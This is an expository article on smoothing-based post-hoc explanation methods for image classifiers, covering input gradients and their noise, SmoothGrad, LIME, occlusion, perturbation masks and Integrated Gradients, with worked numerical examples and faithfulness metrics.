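# Smoothing-based post-hoc explanation methods for neural networks

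## Input gradients as explanations, and why they look noisy

A saliency map is an image of scores, one per input pixel, meant to show how much each pixel matters to a neural network's output. The simplest way to get the scores is to differentiate the output with respect to the input. Maps made this way tend to look grainy, with bright specks scattered across the object and the background in no pattern a human viewer can make out. Smoothing-based methods reduce this graininess. Some average the maps of many slightly altered copies of the input, as in the technique that Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017). Others average over altered weights or internal activations, or blur the finished map.

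These are post-hoc explanations, computed from a trained model without changing it. Ante-hoc simplification instead designs or trains the network so that its unprocessed explanations are simple. Both approaches can produce a clean map, but a clean map may not be stable, meaning that it stays roughly the same after small changes to the input or training run. A map that is both clean and stable may still misrepresent the network.

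### From class score to saliency map

An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Let S(x) be the score for one class, such as "gazelle", where x lists the image's pixel values. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, for which the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear overall, but near a particular image its score can be approximated by a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) whose weights are the partial derivatives of S at that image. These derivatives make up the gradient, which is called the "raw gradient" when unsmoothed and VanillaGrad in some papers. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. A colour image has three derivatives per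 pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. For inputs other than images, importance values of this kind are called attributions.

The maps do carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and reached 46.4% error with a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which was also trained on object locations, reached 29.9%.

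A made-up network with two pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1, shows how the gradient behaves:

S(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common nonlinear function in image networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (0.8, 0.49), the first unit receives 0.29 and is on, while the second receives −0.01 and is off. The score is 0.58 and the gradient is (2, 2), so brightening either pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02. The saliency map therefore gives both pixels the same value.

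### Why the gradient jumps

Brightening the second pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 switches on the second unit. The score barely moves, from 0.58 to 0.59, but the gradient becomes (2, −1). After a change that no viewer would notice, brightening the second pixel further lowers the class score instead of raising it.

For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, every ReLU network is a linear function with a constant gradient. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) defines a linear region as a connected patch of input space with one such pattern, and notes that adjacent regions occasionally share the same function. Usually their functions differ, and the gradient jumps at the border. Leaky ReLUs and maxout units, which are also piecewise linear, divide the input space in the same way, according to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024). *Complexity of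 Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in an untrained network, the average number of regions along a straight line grows in proportion to the number of units. The average distance to the nearest border shrinks in inverse proportion, so a very small step can cross a border in a large network.

Borders make gradients look noisy only if the gradients on either side differ substantially. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured this in networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar values. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before, an effect they called shattering.

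Balduzzi and colleagues prove this by writing the derivative as a sum over all the routes through the network, where a route contributes only if every unit along it is on. They assume that for a typical pair of inputs, half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of one input's open routes that are also open for the other, so the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers, and is about one in a thousand after ten layers. Gradients shatter much less in residual networks, which have extra connections that carry signals around layers. With the usual normalisation and some rescaling, the correlation falls only as 1/√L, and the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer network whose layers are scaled down to a tenth.

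The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, so it cannot by itself explain why the maps of trained classifiers look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues examined a trained classifier. They took one image, added noise too faint for a human to see, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives varied widely, by amounts that were large even compared with the largest entry in the whole gradient. This is only one pixel in one image, but the fluctuation evidently persists after training.

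Gradients can also mislead by being too small. An important feature can have a small gradient because of saturation, where the score has levelled off and a further small change in the feature barely changes it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises f by 0.993, almost its whole range, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034. A raw gradient map would show this feature as nearly black.

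### Convolution and low-pass filtering

Convolving a function with a Gaussian replaces its value at each point with a weighted average of the values around that point, with weights that follow a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets how wide the neighbourhood is. One can estimate the same average by evaluating the function on many copies of the input, each with its own random Gaussian noise added, and averaging the results. In this case σ is called the noise scale.

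In the two-pixel network, averaging the gradient over noise with σ = 0.05 makes it change less abruptly. At (0.8, 0.49), the noise switches the second unit on about 42% of the time, so the second pixel's average derivative is 2 − 3 × 0.42, or 0.74. At (0.8, 0.51), it is 0.26. The raw derivative drops from 2 to −1 between the same two points.

Such averaging is a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation. With σ = 0.05, a wave that repeats once per unit of brightness keeps 95% of its height because the function hardly changes within the neighbourhood, while one that repeats ten times per unit keeps less than 1% because its peaks and troughs cancel. Differentiation has the opposite effect, because the steepness of a wave depends on its speed as well as its height. A ripple a tenth as high as another but a hundred times as fast has a gradient ten times as large.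 *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) accordingly describes the gradient as a high-pass filter, which exaggerates the network's fast variation.

### Two kinds of fast variation

"Fast" and "high-frequency" have two meanings in this literature, and mixing them up causes much confusion. For the waves just described, they refer to how quickly the output changes as a pixel gets brighter. They can also refer to variation across the image plane, where neighbouring pixels of one map have very different scores, which people see as grain.

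Averaging a gradient map over noisy copies of the input is different from blurring the map across neighbouring pixels. For example, if a linear model scores a strip of pixels by adding up the brightness of every other pixel, the gradient along the strip is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for every image. Averaging over noisy copies changes nothing, since every copy has the same gradient, but blurring flattens the map to about one half everywhere. The blurred map looks cleaner but gives credit to pixels that don't affect the score, while the original is exactly right even though it looks like noise.

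In the opposite case, the score depends only on the strip's average brightness, but it oscillates rapidly as that brightness changes. Every pixel then has the same derivative, so each map is uniform and blurring doesn't change it. But the map's value still fluctuates sharply as the image gets brighter, and only averaging over slightly brighter and darker copies reduces these fluctuations.

Researchers use both senses of frequency. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour analyse frequency along pixel values and warn readers not to confuse it with the spatial frequency used in image processing. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measure spatial frequency in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They split a map into waves across the image, plot the strength of the waves against their frequency and fit a straight line. The map is smooth if the line slopes steeply downward and grainy if the slope is near zero.

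The two kinds of roughness may be linked. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) state a theorem, informally in the main text, for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other. It links the strength of the very highest frequencies in the network's response to pixel values with the strength of the very highest spatial frequencies in its gradient map. They also trained otherwise identical networks with the corner of the ReLU rounded off to different degrees, and found that sharper corners gave grainier maps. If the theorem holds generally, the two kinds of roughness tend to occur together in image classifiers. But it covers only the very highest frequencies, and its proof assumes a network with at least one sharp change, which the every-other-pixel score lacks. The theorem also doesn't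 make input averaging and map filtering the same operation.

### Candidate causes of the noise

Explanations for the grain are plentiful, and several could be true at once:

- The maps may be accurate, with pixels scattered over the image really being central to the decision. Smilkov and colleagues mention this possibility, but their own conjecture is that the derivative fluctuates meaninglessly at small scales.
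- Saturation may dim the features that matter.
- Irrelevant features may pass through the ReLUs and leave nonzero gradients behind them. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed this after complaining that nobody had rigorously verified the earlier hypotheses.
- Max-pooling and striding, two ways in which networks shrink an image between layers, may print a pattern on the gradient. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the gradient flows back to that one position and no other. Muzellec and colleagues hold this view.
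- The network may truly depend on sharp transitions, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue, or differentiation may exaggerate fine detail that matters little.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

### Faithfulness, stability, and insertion and deletion scores

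If the grain in a gradient map accurately reflects the model, removing it makes the map a worse explanation, even if it looks better. Judging a smoothing method therefore requires some measure of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to separate faithfulness from other criteria for explanations and to treat it as a matter of degree.

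There is no single agreed measure of a map's faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey describe one called infidelity, which uses the map to predict how the score will change when the input changes, and averages the squared error of the prediction. The size of the change matters a good deal, because a map can be faithful at a point but not over the neighbourhood around it. At (0.8, 0.49), the two-pixel network has the gradient (2, 2), which is exactly right for tiny steps. But if the second pixel is brightened by 0.3, the gradient predicts that the score will rise by 0.6, when it actually falls by 0.27.

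Stability is a separate criterion. Sarpong and Commey define a strict version, Lipschitz stability, which requires that the explanation never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The raw gradient of a ReLU network generally fails this, because two inputs on either side of a border between linear regions can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount. Muzellec and colleagues use a more practical measure, the distance between the explanations of an image and a noisy copy of it. Another test is to retrain the network from a different random start and compare the maps. None of these tests shows that a method explains anything, since one that returned the same map for every image and every network would pass them all perfectly.

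The most widely used faithfulness tests for images come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Petsiuk and colleagues objected to judging maps by hand-drawn boxes around objects, since a network may well recognise a car by the road under it. Their deletion test removes pixels from the image, highest-scoring first, and plots the class probability after each removal. A good map makes the probability collapse early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with the image's detail removed and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result faithfulness.

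The deletion and insertion scores both depend on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion they used a heavily blurred copy of the image, because pixels added to a plain canvas form shapes of their own, and a network may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. The two scores can also rank maps differently. Deletion starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts far from it, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in more of the secondary evidence. Blurring spreads a map out, so a smoothed map may score better on insertion for that reason alone.

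## Smoothed explanations before SmoothGrad

Researchers smoothed explanations well before 2017, mostly to address problems other than grainy maps. Some classifiers output only a label, so they have no useful gradient. Others have a gradient that vanishes at the input of interest, or give strange outputs for edits that would never occur in a photograph. Examining the model's behaviour over a neighbourhood instead of at a single point helps with all of these problems. The explanation then describes the neighbourhood rather than the point, which some authors acknowledged much more openly than others.

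### Imitating the classifier

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2010) defines an explanation as the gradient of a class probability at the input. Some models compute a smooth probability, so the gradient is available directly. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such gradient because it gives each input the majority label of the closest training examples. For classifiers like this, Baehrens and colleagues built a differentiable approximation of the classifier and used its gradient.

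They first run the classifier g on a set of points x₁, …, xₙ and record its labels, which may differ from the true ones. They then place a Gaussian bump of width σ on every point. The imitation's probability for class c at a new input x is the share of the total bump height at x that comes from points labelled c:

p̂(c | x) = Σ_{i: g(xᵢ) = c} k(x − xᵢ) / Σᵢ k(x − xᵢ), where k(z) = exp(−‖z‖² / 2σ²)

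This is a Parzen-window estimate, a standard way to turn scattered points into a smooth function. The explanation vector is the gradient of the probability that the label differs from the one g gave, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes g's label less likely.

Baehrens and colleagues chose the width σ that made the imitation's labels differ from g's least often, and they reported how often they differed. For a nearest-neighbour classifier of iris flowers, the best σ was 0.26, with an error of 3%. For a support vector machine that distinguished handwritten 2s from 8s, the imitation gave a different label on 2% of the test images.

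However, matching labels is a weak check on a gradient. Suppose there are only two data points, one at 0 that g labels as class A and one at 1 that it labels as class B. The formula then gives p̂(B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 0.5)/σ²)), which crosses one half at x = 0.5 for any width σ, so every σ produces the same labels. But the slope at x = 0.2 is 0.71 when σ = 0.5 and less than a billionth when σ = 0.1.

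Baehrens and colleagues ran into this problem with a support vector machine trained on two-dimensional toy data. The width that best matched the machine's labels, σ = 0.00069, gave sensible vectors along the class borders and zero vectors everywhere else. With σ = 0.1, vectors deep inside a class also pointed towards the other class, which Baehrens and colleagues considered more useful in practice. With σ = 1.0, some vectors pointed the wrong way. They acknowledged that the narrowest width imitated the machine most accurately, so the explanation they preferred came from a less accurate imitation. They also noted that two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, even if they work differently inside.

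### A local linear fit

A Parzen imitation has to cover the whole input space. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a new and much simpler stand-in around each input. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of them and records the class probability f(z) for each altered image z. Then it fits a linear function g, whose inputs z′ record which super-pixels are still visible, by minimising

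Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original image x and the altered image z. Altered images closer to the original count for more, and σ sets how quickly their influence falls with distance. LIME also limits how many super-pixels can have a nonzero weight, and uses the super-pixel weights as the explanation.

This smooths the explanation by averaging the model's response over many altered images during the fit and by giving all the pixels in a super-pixel the same score.

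Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as a model and discuss how it can fail. If f is strongly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear g. Super-pixels can also be unsuitable features for the explanation. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", hiding patches will not reveal why. The altered images and the network's outputs for them are already available, so one can measure how well g fits and show the result to the user.

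They also tested LIME on classifiers whose important features they knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME found over 90% of these words on average. A Parzen imitation found far fewer, probably because it is hard to imitate an entire classifier with so many input features. Logistic regression suits LIME because it is close to linear. Decision trees are not close to linear, but LIME also found over 90% of the words they used.

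In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

LIME's scores depend on a random sample of altered images, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that fitting the linear model introduces.

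### Patches and masks

A simpler approach, occlusion, is to hide part of the image and measure the effect on the network. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a grey square moves across the image in fixed steps, and the change in the network's activations at each position becomes one value in a heat map. A later variant fills the square with random pixels.

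The size of the square determines how much detail the map can show. The linear model from the previous section adds up the brightness of every other pixel in a strip. If every pixel has brightness 1, a patch that blacks out two neighbouring pixels always hides exactly one that the model uses, so the score falls by 1 wherever the patch lands and the map is uniform. Each measurement is correct for the patch as a whole, but it would be a mistake to read the map as scores for single pixels. Occlusion tests the original network rather than a simpler substitute, but the pictures with grey squares may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

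Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser choose the shape of the hidden region. A mask m gives each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete), where deleting usually means heavy blurring. The optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

λ · Σ(1 − m) + (class probability of the edited image)

so it deletes as little as possible while making the class probability collapse. Without further constraints, this went wrong. One mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, which should have deleted a pole, added sharp marks to the sky instead. Both edits fooled the network, but neither showed which part of the image it normally relies on.

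Fong and Vedaldi therefore made the mask smooth. They optimised a coarse 28 × 28 grid, enlarged it by a factor of eight and blurred it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. They also penalised the mask's total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values differ, and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels during optimisation. Except for the random shifts, these steps smooth the explanation across the image plane and leave the network's response unchanged.

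They explained that, although artefacts are a real part of a network's behaviour, they wanted to describe how it behaves under normal conditions. However, a smooth mask cannot single out scattered pixels, even if the network depends on them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls these optimisation tricks "key to providing visually compelling explanations". *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) presents a successor method that makes smoothness part of the definition. The user fixes the mask's area, and the search considers only sufficiently smooth masks.

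Anyone can test a mask by editing the image and running the network on it again. In one photograph of a truck, blurring a box chosen with the help of the learned mask sharply reduced the probability of "truck". Blurring a box on the rear bumper, which another explanation method had highlighted, instead raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Averaging along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, were concerned with saturation. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. For images the baseline is usually all black. The score of feature i is

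IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over all the features. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F, and each feature's term in the sum integrates to that feature's score.

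The two-pixel network from the previous section shows how much this steadies the result. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the pixels 0.360 and 0.220 at (0.8, 0.49), which add up to the class score of 0.58. At (0.8, 0.51) it gives 0.379 and 0.211, which add up to 0.59. The unit that makes the raw derivative jump between these inputs is on for only the last 2% of the path, so it hardly affects the average. But the second pixel's positive score of 0.211 could mislead someone who wants to know what to change, because the slope for that pixel is negative at this input. The score reflects the whole change from black, and the slope at the input contributes only a small part of it.

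In practice, a sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) and to take more steps if they don't.

This check can catch numerical errors, but it can't show that the credit went to the right features. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics averages each feature's effect over the possible orders of switching the features from baseline to input, and gives each feature half the credit. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other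 is somewhat subjective.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that completeness guarantees a nonzero score for a feature that changes the output on its own. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) later confirms this for Integrated Gradients, but shows that completeness does not guarantee it for every attribution method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the integral may not be well defined for networks with ReLU or max functions. For example, with min(x₁, x₂) and the input (1, 1), the whole path lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient doesn't exist.

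With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no attribution even if the network responds to its blackness. Multiplying by this factor also adds the image's own contrast to the map, which can make the map look more meaningful than the averaged gradients alone would.

### Smoothing for other purposes

Adding noise to inputs was already common in the 1990s as a way of training networks that generalise better. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, showed that the network then effectively learns the convolution of the original target with the noise distribution. For a network f with one input, a target t and a small noise scale σ, the average squared error over noisy copies is roughly

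(f(x) − t)² + σ² f′(x)² + σ² (f(x) − t) f″(x)

The last term can be large and negative, which causes problems if the extra terms are used directly as a penalty. Bishop (1995) proved in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that, for training, the penalty reduces to a form with only first derivatives. Training with noise therefore discourages steep slopes. It changes the network itself, and the raw gradient still describes the model in use exactly. Adding noise only when computing an explanation leaves the network unchanged.

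Blurring has a similar history in feature visualisation, where an optimiser adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until it strongly excites a chosen neuron. Without constraints, the optimiser tends to produce "nonsensical high-frequency patterns", a phrase *I know it when I see it* (2017) quotes from earlier work. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used a total-variation penalty for the related task of reconstructing an image from a network's internal representation of it. Vedaldi later used the same kind of penalty for the masks. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes other work that suppressed fine detail by blurring the artificial image, and also set weak pixels to zero.

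These researchers described their penalties as assumptions about what natural images look like. *I know it when I see it* treats the penalty as itself an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the picture. A smooth image of a dog's face shows what excites the neuron among natural-looking images, but the neuron may respond even more strongly to something that looks like static.

### Stand-ins that can be checked

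Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report them. Early work reported its assumptions fairly well but offered very different kinds of checks.

| Method | What it smooths | Neighbourhood | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parzen imitation (Baehrens and colleagues) | The classifier's labels | Gaussian bumps around labelled points | How often the imitation's labels differ from the classifier's |
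| LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) | The model's response, and scores within a super-pixel | Images with some super-pixels greyed out | Error of the linear fit on those images |
| Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus) | Scores across a patch | The area of the patch | Each score is itself a measurement |
| Smooth masks (Fong and Vedaldi) | The mask | Neighbouring pixels and small shifts of the image | Edit the image and rerun the network |
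| Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) | The gradient | Straight line from the baseline | Whether the scores add up |

Baehrens and colleagues and Ribeiro and colleagues build a substitute model and state that they are explaining it. Anyone can run the substitute alongside the original and count the differences. Averaging gradients produces only a list of scores, with no second model to run and no error to report. Gradients of 3 and −3 average to zero, as do two gradients of zero, so the average doesn't show whether the network is steep or flat. The two approaches differ more in practice than in mathematics. Galinkin (2022) reports in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that a version of LIME for continuous inputs gives the same explanation on average as SmoothGrad when both use the same Gaussian noise.

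Both approaches appear in the 2010 paper. In an appendix, Baehrens and colleagues consider a classifier whose training data contains a single outlier that distorts the gradients at all nearby points. They suggest replacing each gradient with the mean of the gradients in a hypercube centred on the point. This is input averaging, proposed seven years before SmoothGrad, with a hypercube where SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise. They say only that the cube should be of "appropriate size", and they propose no measure of fit like the one they reported for the Parzen imitation.

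## SmoothGrad and its squared and variance forms

Smilkov and colleagues gave the name SmoothGrad to averaging a network's gradients over copies of an input with added Gaussian noise. This average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network. Two later variants average the squares of the gradients or take their variance. Neither is the gradient of the blurred network, and both can rank pixels in the opposite order from SmoothGrad. Some software computes the squared variant under the name SmoothGrad.

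### The procedure

To explain the score S that a network gives an image x for some class, SmoothGrad takes four steps:

1. Choose a noise scale σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make a noisy copy of the image by adding to each pixel value its own random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the gradient of S at the noisy copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n gradients, then average them pixel by pixel.

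As a formula,

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is a fresh draw of noise

Smilkov and colleagues measured σ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They compared noise levels on five photographs of gazelles and settled on 10–20%, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change in the maps beyond about 50 copies, so a typical map takes about 50 times as much computation as a raw gradient.

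The averaged gradients still have signs, so displaying them as an image requires further choices. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer images by showing absolute values. They suggested that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. The sign is informative in the MNIST dataset, where the handwritten digits are always white. Smilkov and colleagues also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map would otherwise look black. Both steps affect how clean the map looks, though neither is part of the smoothing.

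A small function shows what the averaging does:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 3x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels relative to mid-grey, so each runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The input being explained is the origin. Overall, the score rises three times as fast with pixel 2 as with pixel 1, but pixel 1 also adds a small ripple that repeats every 0.126 units of brightness. The derivative for pixel 1 is 1 + 5 cos(50x₁), which is 6 at the origin, and the derivative for pixel 2 is always 3. The raw gradient therefore ranks pixel 1 first.

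When σ = 0.1 (10% of the range), cos(50ε) averages e^(−50²σ²/2) = e^(−12.5), about four millionths. SmoothGrad gives 1 for pixel 1 and 3 for pixel 2, which reverses their ranking.

Each ranking is correct for a different size of change. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the score by 0.058, almost twice the 0.030 from pixel 2. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises the score by only 0.004, while the same change to pixel 2 raises it by 0.3.

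### Judging the maps by eye

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on Inception v3, a photograph classifier trained on ImageNet, and on a small network for MNIST digits. They looked for two qualities in the maps, visual coherence and discriminativity, and ran no quantitative test because, they argued, nobody has a correct map to compare against. A map has visual coherence if its highlights fall on the object rather than the background. It has discriminativity if, in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the maps for "monkey" and "spoon" each concentrate on the named object.

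Smilkov et al. judged coherence by inspecting a random sample of 200 images. They found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or Integrated Gradients, but gave no counts. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as gradients pass back through the ReLUs, gave the sharpest maps on some images but tended to fail on those with uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. To judge discriminativity, they scaled the maps for two classes to the same range and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the two objects best and Guided Backpropagation worst.

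The same averaging also made Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps more coherent. Training the network on noisy images gave cleaner maps too, and combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest.

A map is visually coherent when it highlights what a person would look at. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and an accurate map of that classifier would fail this criterion because it would highlight the snow. The 200 images are therefore reasonable evidence that SmoothGrad's maps look cleaner, but very weak evidence that they are more faithful.

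### The argument for averaging

Smilkov and colleagues also gave a reason to expect the averaged map to be better. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The network's derivatives fluctuate sharply over changes too small for a person to see.
2. These fluctuations are essentially meaningless.
3. A local average of the derivatives is therefore more meaningful than the derivative at a single point.

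Their evidence for the first premise is the pixel whose derivatives they tracked between two images that looked identical. For the second, they point out that ordinary training does nothing to encourage derivatives to vary smoothly. This helps explain why derivatives are rough, but doesn't show that the roughness is meaningless. In the worked example, the ripple is as much a part of f as the trend is. Someone studying adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier, would want to know about the ripple.

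The argument also doesn't account for the scale of the noise. The two identical-looking images differed by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. SmoothGrad's usual noise is plainly visible, at 10–20% of the pixel range, which is 10 to 20 times as much if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If invisible fluctuations are meaningless, that justifies averaging over invisible changes, but averaging over visible ones needs a further reason.

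Smilkov and colleagues called this explanation a conjecture with a "plausibility argument" behind it, and asked for evidence for or against it. They also suggested another possible cause, that random noise affects some textures more than others, which might explain why the method works best on uniform backgrounds.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Whatever the merits of that argument, one can say exactly what SmoothGrad computes. Let p be the Gaussian distribution of the noise. The blurred model f ∗ p gives each input the average score of its noisy copies:

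(f ∗ p)(x) = E[f(x + ε)] = ∫ f(x + t) p(t) dt

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, and E for the average over the noise. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

∇(f ∗ p)(x) = ∫ ∇f(x + t) p(t) dt = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Blurring the gradient gives the same result as taking the gradient of the blurred model: ∇(f ∗ p) = (∇f) ∗ p. SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of copies grows. In the worked example, the blurred model is almost exactly x₁ + 3x₂, whose gradient is (1, 3).

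The derivation moves the derivative inside the average. This is valid for ReLU networks because their output is continuous, its slopes are bounded near any input, and its gradient is undefined only on the borders between linear regions, where a noisy copy of the input has zero probability of landing. The step fails for models whose output jumps. For example, a classifier that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has a zero gradient everywhere except at the threshold, so its gradients average to zero. But its blurred output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with a slope of about 0.4/σ at the steepest point.

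A second form of the identity covers such models too. Substituting u = x + t turns the blurred model into ∫ f(u) p(u − x) du, where x appears only inside p. The gradient of p(u − x) with respect to x is p(u − x)(u − x)/σ², so

∇(f ∗ p)(x) = E[f(x + ε) ε] / σ²

SmoothGrad can also be estimated from the model's outputs alone. For each pixel, this form multiplies the score of every noisy copy by the noise added to that pixel, averages the products and divides by the noise variance. This amounts to dividing the covariance of the score and the noise by the variance of the noise, which is the standard formula for the slope of a least-squares line. This is why SmoothGrad agrees on average with the version of LIME that Galinkin studied.

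The two forms have the same average but very different sampling errors. Suppose a linear model gives the same weight w to each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image. Every noisy copy has the same gradient, so the gradient form is exact after one copy. In the output form, the noise in every other pixel also changes the score. Subtracting f(x) from each score reduces the error, but with 50 copies the estimate for one pixel still has a standard error of about 55w. Reducing this to 0.1w would take about 15 million copies. For large images, gradients are therefore the practical choice whenever they are available.

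For a linear model, SmoothGrad simply returns the raw gradient, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out.

Gaussian noise can push pixels beyond their valid range, so the blurred model also includes the network's responses to images that could not exist. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise. Every photograph had out-of-range values, which made up 12.6% of all noisy pixel values. Clipping would bring these values back into range, but the average gradient at the clipped copies would no longer be the gradient of f ∗ p.

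### Taking absolute values too early

The identity holds only if the derivatives keep their signs until after the averaging. In the worked example, the derivative for pixel 1 ranges from −4 to 6 depending on the point. Positive and negative values cancel in the average, leaving the trend of 1. Taking absolute values first prevents this cancellation and gives an average of 3.25. Pixel 2 still gets 3, so pixel 1 ranks first again.

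The average of the absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, and the two are equal only if the derivative never changes sign among the noisy copies. Taking absolute values before averaging therefore raises scores the most for pixels whose derivatives change sign.

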